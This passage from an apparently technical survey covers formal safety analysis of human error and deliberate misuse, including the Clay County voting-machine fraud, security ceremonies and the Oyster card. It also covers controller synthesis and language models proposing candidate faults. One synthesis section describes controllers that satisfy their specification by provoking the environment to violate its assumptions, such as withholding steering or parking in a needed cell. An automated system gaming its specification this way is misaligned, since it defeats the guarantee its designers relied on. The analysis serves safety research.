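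The final sentences were far lighter than the original ones. Fox News (2014) reports that the former judge Cletus Maricle was first sentenced to more than 26 years. After the guilty pleas, according to WOUB's *Ex-judge, 3 Others Sentenced In Vote Fraud Case* (2014), a judge sentenced Maricle and three others to the time they had already served. Three of the four, including Maricle, also received 100 days of home confinement.

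The vote buying is better established than the theft of votes on the machines. When the U.S. Attorney's Office announced the pleas, it described bribes and the appointment of corrupt election officers, but not altered ballots. The evidence that ballots were altered consists of the prosecution's case and a verdict that no longer stands, so the model can fairly be called a reconstruction of what prosecutors alleged.

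The allegation also differs from the model because the model's voter forgets to confirm, whereas poll workers in Clay County allegedly told voters to leave. Matt Blaze, a computer scientist who had led a security review of the iVotronic, discusses the indictment in *Is the e-voting honeymoon over?* The manufacturer's standard instructions described pressing the machine's illuminated red "VOTE" button as the last step. On the version in Clay County, this button apparently led to one more screen, where the voter had to confirm. A voter who followed the printed instructions would have left too early even without a dishonest poll worker. As with the Therac-25, the model's expected user behaved differently from a user who followed the real instructions.

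(Blaze reads the indictment as saying that the officials discovered this weakness around June 2004. That is hard to reconcile with the court's statement that the county introduced electronic machines in 2006.)

Blaze's team examined the iVotronic for the state of Ohio in 2007 and found numerous ways to tamper with it. Neither that review nor any other published analysis identified the problem with the confirmation screen. Usability and security researchers could each overlook it, because it was a confusing interface that made election fraud possible. Checking a formal model reveals the problem immediately if the model includes both the early exit and the corrupt official. However, the researchers built their models after the indictment, so their success does not show that they would have thought to include both beforehand.

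Most of the alleged fraud lies outside the model. According to prosecutors' figures reported by Fox News, the conspirators paid more than 8,000 people for their votes in one election and changed 150 votes on the machines. When a voter sells a vote, the machine still records what the voter selected, so the integrity property holds. Some poll workers also entered the booth with the voter on the pretext of helping. The model cannot represent this because its booth never holds two people. Meira-Góes and colleagues treat the booth as part of the controller, so no deviation in the environment can change that rule.

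### Mistakes and malice in the same check

Mistakes and malice have different causes and call for different remedies but, as with the press, the result of a yes-or-no safety check does not depend on motive. A careless official and a corrupt one who can take the same actions in the same states are modelled by the same transition system, and the model checker looks for the worst sequence in either case. A controller that tolerates a set of mistakes therefore also tolerates an attacker who can do only those things.

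Motive matters earlier, when the analyst decides what to put into the model, and most obviously in the choice of actions. Bolton and colleagues generate errors from a task and limit how many can occur, because people rarely make five unrelated slips in a row. That limit makes sense for mistakes, but it can exclude deliberate misuse. The official in the voting model presses *back* twice, chooses another candidate, votes and confirms. This would be hard to believe as a series of accidents, and a limit of one or two errors would exclude it, but someone who wants to change the vote would take every step on purpose.

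Corrupt people can also do things that are not part of anyone's task, such as lying to voters. *What Are the Threats?*, by Sempreboni, Bella and colleagues, distinguishes research on people's own errors from research on behaviour that a third party induces by deception or coercion. The Clay County voters' early exit would be behaviour of the second kind, because it was part of someone else's plan. The voters meant no harm and may have believed they had finished.

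The actions available to a person also depend on what they know. If the official learned the password, *pass* would become available, and the official could enter an empty booth and vote without waiting for anyone's mistake. The official could steal the password or find it where a voter had left it in the booth. An honest person's mistake can therefore give a dishonest person new actions, which an analysis of the mistake alone would miss.

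Coordination is fairly easy to handle if the model includes everyone involved, because a model checker explores every order in which they can act, including those that would require a conspiracy. Deciding whom to treat as corrupt is harder. In Clay County, the Board of Elections consisted of the county clerk, the sheriff and one commissioner from each of the two main parties. It appointed election officers and certified the results. Prosecutors alleged that the board itself was the criminal enterprise, so a model that treated certification as an independent check on the poll workers would have left out the main problem.

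Unlike voters who make mistakes, people who act deliberately look for another method when a redesign blocks the first. Blaze suspects that the Kentucky officials would have done this if a new interface had stopped them, and might have found one of the machine's many other weaknesses. Checking a redesign against the same deviated environment covers every new combination of the old actions, but not actions that nobody needed before, such as paying voters once officials can no longer change ballots on the machine.

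The last difference is frequency. Suppose 1% of voters forget to confirm. If officials only exploit the mistakes they find, this figure is a rough guide to how many votes are at risk. If they tell voters to leave before confirming, almost every voter at one polling place might do so while the rate elsewhere stays at 1%, so an average from honest elections would be a poor estimate of the risk.

The frequency of checks also matters when voters themselves are supposed to detect fraud. *vVote* (Culnane, Ryan and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that took 1,121 votes in the November 2014 state election in Victoria, Australia. Voters could check that their ballots were printed correctly and later look up their encrypted votes on a public list. Nobody has to trust the machines or the officials for the integrity of the votes, but enough voters have to carry out the checks.

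A simple calculation shows why. If each voter checks with probability q, and a check always exposes an altered vote, the chance that F altered votes all escape notice is

(1 − q)^F

With q = 5% and F = 150, this is about 0.05%. But the formula assumes that voters are as likely to check altered votes as unaltered ones. A corrupt official could alter only the votes of people who are unlikely to check, or could fail to mention the checks. Culnane and colleagues warn that if nobody at a polling place tells voters how to confirm their ballots, there is no evidence to support any of the votes cast there.

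Even so, the case for completely separate analyses is weak. The safety check should cover both mistakes and deliberate misuse, or it will miss failures like the one in the voting machine.

### Security ceremonies

Security protocol researchers have had a precise model of malicious behaviour for decades. The usual attacker, named after Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao, controls the network and can read, block and alter every message, but cannot break the cryptography. The model assumes that everyone else follows the protocol exactly. In *X-Men*, Sempreboni and Viganò call this a "black&white" view and object that human users are neither attackers nor honest processes.

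Carl Ellison's concept of a security ceremony was an early way to extend a protocol to human participants. Its communication links include screens, conversations and physical objects that carry data. A ceremony also covers steps that a protocol designer might assume happen safely, such as delivering a password to a customer, so researchers can analyse that delivery like any other message. By this standard, the voting system includes what a poll worker tells a voter about the last screen.

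Basin and colleagues added human error to this kind of analysis using Tamarin, a tool that can prove properties of a protocol for any number of simultaneous runs. At one extreme is an infallible human, who follows the protocol exactly, like the expected user of a normative environment. At the other is the untrained human from the first section, who knows nothing about the protocol. Radomirovic (2016), in *Human Errors in Security Protocols*, describes a trained person as someone who generally follows rules, such as never typing a password into somebody else's computer.

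One approach starts with an untrained human and adds rules that remove behaviour. A bank can use it to find out which rules its customers would have to learn before a protocol is safe. The other approach starts with the expected user and adds behaviour in the form of deviations, so the bank can find out which lapses the protocol survives. The first approach is less likely to overlook a mistake, because it begins with all possible mistakes.

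Basin and colleagues' comparison of phone-based protocols, described in the first section, always includes an attacker, so its results concern mistakes that somebody exploits. Sempreboni and Viganò wanted to study mistakes that cause harm even without an attacker.

### Mutations and the Oyster card

Sempreboni and Viganò start with the expected behaviour and mutate it in three ways. A person can skip an action, replace one message with another or add an action. Their tool, X-Men, generates the mutated versions and passes them to Tamarin.

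If X-Men changed only the human's part, Tamarin would often find no attack. The run would stop whenever the person sent m′ instead of the expected message m and the specification defined no reply to m′. A real system might still reply, because programmers often add code for cases that the specification left out. X-Men therefore also changes the system's part so that it accepts m′ and continues. Sempreboni and Viganò call this change a matching mutation.

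This makes the results different from those in the earlier sections. Zhang and colleagues and Meira-Góes and colleagues change the environment and leave the controller C alone, so their counterexamples show that C fails. X-Men may also replace C with a C′ that tolerates the person's mistake in a particular way. An attack on C′ shows that the real system would be vulnerable if it behaved like C′. Sempreboni and Viganò accept this and suggest using the attacks as test cases for the actual software.

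Their main example is the Oyster fare system from the previous section. They model a journey on the London Underground in more detail:

1. The passenger touches the card on a reader at the entrance gate.
2. The gate writes its own identifier on the card.
3. At the end of the journey, the passenger touches the card on a reader at the exit gate, which reads the balance and the identifier of the entrance gate.
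4. The exit gate calculates the fare and deducts it from the balance.

The fare is correct only if the passenger touches in and out with the same card, and each mutation breaks this condition. A passenger who skips one of the touches makes what the operator calls an incomplete journey, and could pay a maximum fare of between £8.00 and £19.80 at the time of the study. A passenger who replaces the Oyster card with a bank card at the exit makes two incomplete journeys and may pay two maximum fares. A passenger who holds a wallet with several cards against the reader adds an action, and the reader may charge the wrong card or more than one.

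No attacker is involved, and the gates work as designed. The passenger makes the mistake and suffers from it. The cards and gates also work correctly in the model of Meira-Góes and colleagues, who report that it tolerates no deviation. But the gates read only cards, so when one card enters and another leaves, the exit gate cannot detect that the same person is carrying both.

The operator deals with this mainly through posters and stickers that tell passengers to touch in and out and keep their cards apart. Sempreboni and Viganò describe this as pushing security from the system to the user. The bedside signs that tell relatives not to press a patient's pump button are a similar remedy.

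The Oyster card is also an example of how a system sometimes has to respond when the user's motive is unknown. A passenger who does not touch in may have forgotten or may be trying to travel without paying. The passenger is liable to a penalty fare in either case, which discourages fare dodgers but also punishes people who forgot.

X-Men found several vulnerabilities in the Oyster ceremony and in a single sign-on service for Google Apps. People had already discovered them by watching the systems in use or by writing alternative models by hand, but X-Men found them automatically. This is a useful test of the method, though predicting an unknown problem would be stronger evidence. Sempreboni and Viganò also based their Oyster model on their own experience as passengers, because they did not have the operator's specification.

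### Combining several threats

A later paper, *Modelling human threats in security ceremonies* by Bella, Giustolisi and Schürmann (2022), arranges combinations of human threats in a lattice, which orders them by which ones contain which others. It starts with four kinds of threat, both intentional and accidental, and uses Tamarin to check each meaningful combination. This is feasible because four threats have at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations. The result is the largest combinations that leave the properties intact, which is the same form as Δ. However, each threat is a general type of behaviour that the analyst has chosen, whereas Δ consists of individual transitions.

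Edstrom, Gjosteen and Heum (2025) apply a similar idea to electronic identity systems, which people use to prove who they are online. They analyse protocols based on passwords, mobile apps and authentication tokens, and test how different combinations of user mistakes affect security. Their framework also lets the analyst choose which participants an attacker has corrupted, so it can represent situations like the one in the voting machine, where one participant makes a mistake and another exploits it.

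*User Identification Procedures with Human Mutations* (Quamara and Viganò, 2025) extends X-Men with a fourth mutation, disorder, in which a person performs the right actions in the wrong order. The case study is an AI-driven reception kiosk designed for the Italian postal company's headquarters in Rome. A guest scans a QR code from an invitation, receives a link by email, clicks it and gets a second QR code that opens the turnstiles. The model assumes secure communication and has no attacker.

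Quamara and Viganò describe three failures step by step:

- The guest clicks a link from a different booking. The turnstile then rejects the guest or, if the system does not compare the bookings, may admit the guest wrongly.
- The guest scans the first code again instead of clicking the link. The kiosk accepts this and sends another link.
- A guest with two bookings scans both codes. The kiosk starts two procedures at once and may authenticate the guest twice.

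Accepting a link from the wrong booking is a more serious failure than sending a second link to the guest's own email address, because it could let a stranger into the building. The second link violates a formal goal about the order of events but does not obviously let a stranger in. The kiosk in the model may include matching mutations, so someone would have to test the real kiosk before concluding that it behaves this way.

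The reported results are also inconsistent in places. Quamara and Viganò write that Tamarin detects no attack when the guest shows the code for a different booking, and that skipped steps do not violate the security goals, but their results table marks attacks in both cases. The three failures above appear in both the text and the table, so those results are more reliable than the rest.

### Election officials who make mistakes

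Models of voting usually treat voters as the source of mistakes and officials as the source of deliberate misuse. Gomen, Karusala and colleagues (2026), in *Bless his heart... he thought all we did was push a button*, studied the mistakes of officials. They interviewed 14 US election officials and surveyed 45, for a total of 50 participants from 20 states. Participants said the design of election technology was a substantial cause of mistakes, along with a lack of money and technical support.

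By the 2024 election, most states had replaced machines like the iVotronic with paper ballots that voters mark by hand or with a device. This removes the modelled flaw, but officials still operate scanners, voter databases and other equipment. In Georgia, for example, election workers accidentally scanned some ballots twice and then could not tell which ones. Gomen and colleagues point out that testing one device at a time may not reveal such problems.

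According to Gomen and colleagues, formal threat models often rely on election officials to detect attacks that the software cannot prevent. Officials also have enough control over the equipment to carry out attacks themselves, and prosecutors have brought two criminal cases against officials for giving others unauthorised access. An analyst can check the system with different groups of officials corrupted, much as Edstrom and colleagues do with the participants in an identity protocol. This avoids assuming that every official is corrupt, which would leave nobody to notice fraud, or that all are honest, which would exclude what prosecutors alleged in Clay County.

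Even after an election, it can be hard to tell a mistake from fraud. In 2020, Antrim County in Michigan reported an incorrect vote count. An election security expert later attributed it to human errors that the software did too little to guard against, but by then it had become central to conspiracy theories about a stolen election. Officials can't tell from a wrong total what caused it, so they need records that show how it came about. According to Blaze, the altered ballots on the iVotronic would have left few such records because the machine stored each one as an ordinary vote.

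## Controllers synthesised from a model of human behaviour

The controllers discussed so far already existed when they were checked. In synthesis, an algorithm constructs the controller from a model of the environment and a property, so the controller satisfies the property by construction. The model of the person therefore affects both the proof and how the controller behaves, including when the person departs from the model.

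### Synthesis as a game

Researchers usually treat synthesis as an endless game between the environment and the controller. At each step the environment chooses an input, such as a driver's movement or another car's position, and the controller responds with an output. A strategy is a rule for choosing each output based on the inputs so far. It wins if the specification holds whatever inputs the environment chooses, and the synthesis algorithm turns a winning strategy into a controller.

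If the environment can do anything, the controller often has no winning strategy. Designers therefore state an assumption A about the environment and a guarantee G, and ask for a controller that satisfies A → G, which means it must ensure G only in runs where A is true.

An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so once the environment violates the assumption A, the formula holds whatever the controller does. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) explain this flaw in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*. One of their examples is a flight control system that assumes fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the synthesised system may stop serving any of them. A human engineer probably wouldn't design it that way, but the algorithm may choose any winning strategy, and optimising for something else, such as circuit size, can favour a bad one.

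### A driver who takes over late

Suppose a car is driving itself towards a barrier that closes its lane. The controller cannot steer around the barrier, so it alerts the driver when the barrier is 8 cells ahead. The car moves 2 cells per step, and the controller can raise or lower this speed by 1 before each step. A driver who takes over before a collision always steers past the barrier.

- A: the driver takes over within three steps of the alert.
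- G: the car never hits the barrier and eventually gets past it.

No controller can ensure G without the driver, because the car would never get past. But A → G has at least two winning strategies. One is to drive on at full speed until the driver takes over. The other is to drive on for three steps and then brake if the driver has not taken over. With a driver who does not respond, they lead to these distances from the barrier:

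| Steps after the alert | Driving on | Braking after three steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 (collision) | 1 |
| 5 | | 1 (stopped) |

The strategies are identical when the driver takes over in time. When the driver is late, A is false and the formula is true in both columns, so the algorithm can return either the car that stops or the one that crashes. An algorithm that minimises the size of the controller would return the one that crashes, because that controller doesn't have to count steps.

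A late takeover is a deviation as defined in the earlier sections. If the only property required is that the car never hits the barrier, the first strategy does not tolerate even one step of delay, while the second tolerates any delay.

A simple repair for this car is to require unconditionally that there be no collisions, and to make only the second half of G depend on A. Driving on is then no longer a winning strategy. This works because the car can stop without help. On ice it might not be able to, in which case safety would depend on the driver and the problem would return.

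### Provoking the violation

A controller can also satisfy A → G by making A false. Suppose "takes over" means that the car has released the steering, and the controller can delay the release. If it holds the steering for three steps while the driver pulls at the wheel, A is false even though the driver reacted at once, and the car may crash without violating the formula. Bloem and colleagues compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player is injured, and then injures one.

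Synthesis tools produce such strategies in practice. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) used the tool slugs to synthesise a controller for a robot that shares a small maze with another robot, under the assumption that the other robot keeps visiting two particular cells. The resulting strategy allowed the first robot to move into one of those cells and stay there for ever. It then never completed its own task, but the formula was still true because the other robot could not meet the assumption.

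Majumdar and colleagues therefore require that the environment always remains able to fulfil its assumptions. Their algorithm takes time quadratic in the number of states, as does the standard algorithm for the same class of specifications. It covers assumptions that something keeps happening, whereas the assumption about the driver has a deadline, but the same requirement would forbid the car to withhold the steering. It would still allow the car to drive on into the barrier, because in that case the driver had the chance to take over in time.

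### Deciding when to alert the driver

Li, Sadigh and colleagues (2014), in *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, start from specifications that no automatic controller can satisfy alone. Their system consists of an automatic controller, a human operator and an advisory controller that tells the operator when to take over. They set four criteria:

- Monitoring: the decision to alert depends on what has happened so far, not on predictions.
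- Minimal intervention: the system minimises a cost that combines the risk of failure with the burden on the operator.
- Prescience: the alert comes at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is the operator's response time.
- Conditional correctness: the automatic controller operates correctly until the alert and for T − 1 steps after it.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Try to synthesise a fully automatic controller. If this succeeds, the system needs no operator.
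2. Otherwise, compute a counterstrategy, which is a plan by which the environment can force a violation, and draw it as a graph.
3. Mark the states where failure is certain. In some, the controller has no permitted move left. In others, the environment can keep the system in a loop where something required never happens.
4. Merge each loop into one node, and remove all nodes fewer than T steps from failure.
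5. Find the cheapest set of edges that cuts every path from the start to the removed region (a minimum cut).
6. Each of these edges is a particular move by the environment. Synthesise the automatic controller under the extra assumption φ that the environment never makes these moves, and alert the operator as soon as it makes one.

The cost of an edge is pen × len / c, where pen is a penalty that the designer chooses, len is the shortest distance to failure, and c is the number of moves open to the environment. Li and colleagues treat these moves as equally likely. An early alert has a higher cost because the operator spends longer in control.

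In the driving example, car A has to follow car B without losing sight of it, while car C can cut in between them. Cars A and C move up to two squares per step and car B up to one. With T = 1, the tool found three moves from the starting position that should trigger an alert, and in all three car C only moves forward. The driver would therefore get alerts in fairly ordinary traffic, even though the method minimises them.

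The guarantee ends T − 1 steps after the alert, by which time Li and colleagues assume that the operator has taken over. A driver who takes over later is as unprotected as in the barrier example. The automatic controller satisfies a formula of the form (φ and A) → G, and the alert occurs exactly when φ becomes false, so from then on the formula places no constraint on the controller. The proof that the next T − 1 steps are safe relies on distances in a graph that includes only moves permitted by the system's rules, so an engineer would need to check that the synthesised controller still follows those rules after an alert.

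### How long drivers take

Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles on drivers taking back control from an automated car, reports a much wider range. In an earlier analysis of 520 takeovers, the mean time in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an average of 2.72. The distributions typically have a long tail of slow drivers, so a T based on the average would be too short for many people.

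The review counts a takeover as complete when the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. A driver can do this before the deadline without knowing what is in front of the car, so the assumption that drivers who take over in time also drive safely needs separate evidence.

A longer T does not solve the problem either, because drivers may regard a very early alert as a false alarm and ignore it, which makes A less likely to hold. Researchers often allow 7 seconds, and recommendations range from 5 to 15. Liang and colleagues propose setting the deadline to the takeover time predicted for the particular driver and situation, plus a buffer. In the studies they compared, the buffer averaged 6 seconds, more than twice the takeover time. They say this approach still needs investigation. Since any prediction will sometimes be wrong, the car also needs a defined behaviour for when the driver misses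 the deadline.

### Operators described by probabilities

The cash machine study described earlier used error probabilities to evaluate finished designs. *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) uses probabilities to synthesise a drone's flight plan. The drone surveys up to six points on a road network. Its operator steers the camera, asks for another loop if the image is poor, and chooses the next road at three checkpoints. In the model, the operator's workload is low or high with equal probability. High workload reduces the chance of a good image, and so does fatigue after a certain number of tasks.

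Feng and colleagues combine this operator model with a drone model in a Markov decision process of about 60,000 states, and compute the best plan for a given objective. In one mission, the drone could finish in about 400 time units with an expected 0.75 visits to restricted zones, or avoid the zones entirely if allowed at least 1,040 time units. They made up the operator's parameters, though the trends follow the human factors literature, so these figures illustrate the method and do not predict real performance.

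The results are averages for an operator with exactly these probabilities. If each attempt gives a good image with probability p and each extra loop takes 10 time units, the expected delay at a survey point is 10(1 − p)/p, which is about 1 time unit for p = 0.9 and 10 for p = 0.5. With a less accurate operator, the mission therefore takes longer on average than predicted. In the experiments, however, the operator's choice of roads changed the trade-off between time and restricted zones more than accuracy or fatigue did. A plan that avoids the zones with a cautious operator may enter them with one who picks other roads.

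Feng and colleagues also drop some of the probabilities and let the operator choose freely, as an opponent in a game. Such an operator could send the drone in circles for ever, so they assume a fixed probability that the operator leaves the choice of road to the drone. Between these extremes, a designer can specify a set of probability distributions, the "admissible operating region". The plan's guarantee covers all operators whose behaviour stays inside this region, and no others. A larger region covers more operators but usually gives a weaker guarantee.

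*Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (2026) addresses this last case by measuring how much disturbance it takes to break a winning strategy, much as Δ describes how much deviation a controller tolerates. According to the paper, neither random noise nor a fully hostile environment captures the advantage of a strategy that keeps a safety margin.

### Best effort in exceptional cases

*Synthesizing Strategies under Expected and Exceptional Environment Behaviors* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2020) uses two environment models. Model A contains the expected behaviours, and A′ also contains the exceptional ones. For the car, A′ could include drivers who take over at any time or never.

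One strategy dominates another under A′ if it achieves the goal in every environment in A′ where the other does, and in at least one more. A strategy is best-effort if no other strategy dominates it. Aminof and colleagues look for a strategy that always achieves the goal under A and is best-effort under A′.

This rules out driving on into the barrier. Both of the car's strategies succeed if the driver takes over within three steps, but only the one that stops also succeeds if the driver takes over at step 6, so it dominates the other.

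Aminof and colleagues prove that if any strategy achieves the goal under A, then some strategy both achieves the goal under A and is best-effort under A′, so the designer gives up nothing in the expected case. They call this result surprising, and it depends on how the assumption is defined. They define A as a set of environment strategies, each of which keeps the assumption true whatever the controller does, so the controller cannot provoke a violation. If A is instead the first half of an implication, the result can fail. In their counterexample, the best strategies for the implication deliberately make the assumption false.

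There can be several best-effort strategies. In another of the paper's examples, a robot with enough battery for 20 steps waits for a lift that should come within 5 steps, and a second lift is 11 steps away. The robot should wait at least 5 steps before trying the second lift, but leaving after 5, 6, 7 or 8 steps is equally good by this definition because the model doesn't specify when the second lift comes.

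A more serious limit is that the definition treats all failures alike. Suppose A′ states that a driver who has not responded after ten steps never will. After ten steps without a response, the car cannot get past the barrier, so every continuation counts as best effort, including starting up again and hitting it. The designer still has to require separately that the car avoid collisions.

The computation can also take a long time. Aminof and colleagues give an algorithm but leave its exact complexity open. Ordinary synthesis from temporal logic can already take time doubly exponential in the length of the specification. For best-effort strategies with a single environment model and goals that the system must reach in finite time, *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) gives a running time that is doubly exponential in the size of the goal but only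 singly exponential in the size of the environment. A short goal in a detailed model of a workplace is therefore easier to handle than a long goal in a simple model.

### Guarantees that weaken in proportion

Nayak, Neider and Zimmermann, in *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis*, want small violations of the assumption to cause at most small violations of the guarantee. They use a temporal logic by Tabuada and Neider that has five truth values instead of two. For the statement "p is always true", these are:

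| Value | Behaviour of p |
|---|---|
| 1111 | true at every step |
| 0111 | false at some steps, but only finitely many |
| 0011 | true infinitely often and false infinitely often |
| 0001 | true at least once, but only finitely often |
| 0000 | never true |

The implication A → G is fully true only if G's value is at least as high as A's. The first violation of A therefore no longer leaves the controller unconstrained.

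Suppose A is "the driver is never late" and G is "the car is never in a collision". If the driver is late at only a few steps, A has the value 0111, and G must have at least that value. But 0111 allows finitely many collisions, so the car could crash after a single late response and still meet the specification. The designer can prevent this by making a collision permanent in the model, like the error state in the press example. One crash then reduces G to 0001, below the required 0111, so the car has to stop when the driver is late.

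Even this does not protect a driver who loses consciousness and never responds, because that driver is late at every step from then on. A then falls to 0001, and a permanent collision becomes acceptable. The five values are a poor measure of harm when one failure can kill, because they measure how often something goes wrong in an infinite run.

Nayak and colleagues also improve on strategies that only secure a fixed value in the worst case. Their adaptive strategies always secure the best value still possible, so the controller takes advantage of an environment that is less hostile than it could be. Such strategies always exist. Computing them takes doubly exponential time, as ordinary synthesis does, and the controller may also need doubly exponential memory.

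A strongly adaptive strategy would also give the environment as many chances as possible to help, but such a strategy may not exist. In the counterexample, the controller can always wait one more round for a helpful move, but if it waits for ever, it loses what it could have secured alone.

*Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) describes controllers that initially rely on their assumptions and adjust when they observe violations. A car could learn this way, over many journeys, that its driver is usually slow to respond. It would still need a safe response to the first late takeover, which would happen before it had learned this.

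## Deciding which deviations are realistic

Every method described so far leaves the analyst to decide which departures from the expected behaviour belong in the model. Even the toy manufacturing cell of Shih and colleagues, mentioned earlier, has 2¹⁰¹ deviations to choose from, or about 2.5 × 10³⁰. Most of them are physically impossible. In one, the machine delivers a finished part although no part has ever arrived.

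Including an impossible deviation wastes computing time and may lead engineers to guard against something that never happens. Excluding a possible one is worse, because it can cause the analysis to miss a possible accident. For example, the press without an interlock has nine candidate transitions, five harmless and four dangerous. If the analyst decides that no worker would start the press with the guard open, or mistake an open guard for a closed one, that removes exactly the four dangerous transitions. The analyst would then conclude that the press tolerates every realistic deviation.

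An environment constraint can exclude impossible deviations, but engineers have to write the relevant physical laws and design assumptions as formal rules. Shih and colleagues tried to save them this work by asking language models which deviations are feasible.

### Asking a language model for candidates

Their prompt contains the transition systems, the meaning of each state and action, the safety property and a plain-language list of physical laws. They ask for all feasible deviations that represent component faults. A conventional program then checks every subset of the proposed transitions against the controller and keeps the largest subsets that the controller tolerates.

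Shih and colleagues tested two language models from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, on the manufacturing cell, the workflow of a Therac-25 nurse and the alternating bit protocol. They then went through the proposals by hand and judged which were feasible:

| | Manufacturing cell | Therac-25 | Alternating bit protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible transitions, including normal ones | 108 | 64 | 2,048 |
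| Proposed by GPT-5.2 | 18 | 9 | 16 |
| of these, feasible | 16 (89%) | 6 (67%) | 10 (63%) |
| Maximal tolerated deviations | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Proposed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 21 | 168 |
| of these, feasible | 14 (54%) | 8 (38%) | 60 (36%) |
| Maximal tolerated deviations | no result in 24 hours | 2 | no result in 24 hours |
| Proposed by both | 14 | 6 | 5 |
| of these, feasible | 13 (93%) | 5 (83%) | 5 (100%) |

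The timeouts happen because the tool checks every subset of the candidates. Claude's 26 candidates for the manufacturing cell have about 67 million subsets, and its 168 candidates for the protocol have about 4 × 10⁵⁰. Shih and colleagues acknowledge that this part of the tool needs improvement.

The percentages show how many proposals were feasible. They do not show how many feasible deviations the language models missed, which matters more for safety, and Shih and colleagues leave that question to future work. But their overlap figures imply a minimum. For the Therac-25, GPT-5.2 found six feasible transitions, Claude found eight, and five were the same, so there are at least 6 + 8 − 5 = 9. GPT-5.2 therefore missed at least three and Claude at least one. The same calculation works for the other cases:

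| | Manufacturing cell | Therac-25 | Alternating bit protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible transitions found by at least one model | 17 | 9 | 65 |
| Missed by GPT-5.2 | at least 1 | at least 3 | at least 55 |
| Missed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 3 | at least 1 | at least 5 |

In every case, a larger share of GPT-5.2's proposals than of Claude's was feasible, but for the protocol GPT-5.2 found at most 10 of 65 feasible transitions (15%). Claude proposed many more transitions, both feasible and infeasible.

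Some feasible transitions may be missing from both models' lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching two samples and counting the animals that appear in both. Their formula gives 10 × 60 / 5 = 120 feasible transitions for the protocol, almost twice as many as the two models found between them. The formula assumes that the samples are independent, but two language models given the same prompt probably omit many of the same transitions, in which case 120 is too low. The estimate is rough because the numbers are small, but it gives no reason to think that the combined list is complete.

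Every deviation that the program reports as tolerated is tolerated in the formal model, because the program checked it. A language model's mistake therefore can't make an unsafe deviation pass. However, the result covers only combinations of the proposed transitions. It doesn't prove that the controller tolerates every realistic deviation, because nobody has shown that the list of transitions is complete.

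A missing candidate can also conceal a dangerous combination. With GPT-5.2's list, the Therac-25 has a single maximal tolerated deviation, made up of seven of the nine proposed transitions. With Claude's list it has two, which means that some transitions are safe separately and unsafe together. GPT-5.2's list gave no sign of this. (The conflict might involve some of the 13 transitions on Claude's list that Shih and colleagues judged infeasible, so it isn't necessarily a real hazard.)

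The prompt is also a poor fit for people. It is written to find component faults that respect physical laws, which makes sense for a machine that jams. But no physical law prevents a nurse from unplugging a pump, and what she is likely to do depends on her habits, what she knows and how busy she is. A corrupt official's misuse is deliberate, not a fault. An engineer using the method could still ask about these things, but the published template doesn't include them.

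For a small system, it would be safer to compute the tolerated deviations without the filter and ask a language model afterwards which of them are realistic. If the model wrongly dismissed one, an engineer could still see it in the results. For larger systems this may be too slow, and the engineer then has to rely on a list of candidates. A long list with many impossible entries is then better than a short one, provided the computation finishes.

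### Comparing the model with what people did

Candidate deviations can also come from records of real behaviour. *Conformance checking* compares an event log, the recorded sequence of actions, with a model of the process. According to *Conformance Checking over Uncertain Event Data* (2020), experts usually design this model to describe how the process should ideally run. The model is therefore similar to a normative environment.

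The standard technique is alignment, which *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) describes as finding the run of the model closest to the recorded trace. An action in the log that the model does not allow at that point counts as inserted, and an action that the model requires but the log lacks counts as missing. Each mismatch has a penalty of 1 under the defaults given in *Conformance Checking of Mixed-paradigm Process Models* (2020), while steps where the trace and the model agree have none. The algorithm looks for the alignment with the lowest total penalty.

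Suppose an observer watches somebody use the iVotronic voting machine and leave without confirming. The best alignment with the expected sequence is:

| Expected | enter | password | select | vote | confirm | exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | enter | password | select | vote | (missing) | exit |
| Cost | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To turn the cost into a score between 0 and 1, called fitness, one divides it by the cost of the worst possible alignment and subtracts the result from 1. The worst alignment matches nothing. It treats all five observed actions as inserted and all six expected actions as missing, so it costs 11. The fitness is

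1 − 1/11 ≈ 0.91

A manager who saw 91% might well be satisfied, although the missing step is the one that lets somebody else change the vote.

A careful voter might reach the last screen, go back twice, select a different candidate, press *vote* again, confirm and exit. This trace has ten actions, four of which are insertions. The worst alignment has a cost of 10 + 6 = 16, so the fitness is 1 − 4/16 = 0.75. The harmless correction therefore scores lower than the dangerous omission.

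The omission is even harder to see in the fitness of a whole log, which is the average over its traces, weighted by how often each occurs. If 1% of voters leave without confirming and the rest follow the model, the log scores 0.999. The omission also lowers fitness less in a longer procedure. One missing step out of 50 gives a fitness of 1 − 1/99, or about 0.99.

An analyst can give some mismatches a higher cost. *Conformance checking* (2020), a literature review, mentions two approaches with cost functions adapted to hospitals. If a missing *confirm* has a cost of 10 and every other mismatch still has a cost of 1, the voter who leaves early scores 0.5 and the one who changes candidate scores 0.84, a more sensible order. But to set these costs, the analyst must already know which step is dangerous, which is what the safety analysis was supposed to find out.

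The individual mismatches are more useful than the score. An analyst can translate each mismatch found in the log into a transition, such as an exit from the state in which the voter should confirm, and add it to the environment. The model checker then determines whether that deviation can cause harm.

A mismatch can sometimes be translated in more than one way. Suppose a nurse should give a drug and then document it, but the log shows the opposite order. In one alignment the documentation came too early, and in another the drug came too late. Both have one insertion and one missing step, so they rank equally. *Mining Insights from Weakly-Structured Event Data* (2019) notes that a trace can have several optimal alignments and that analysts often need only one. For safety, the analyst should look at all of them, since they may suggest different transitions.

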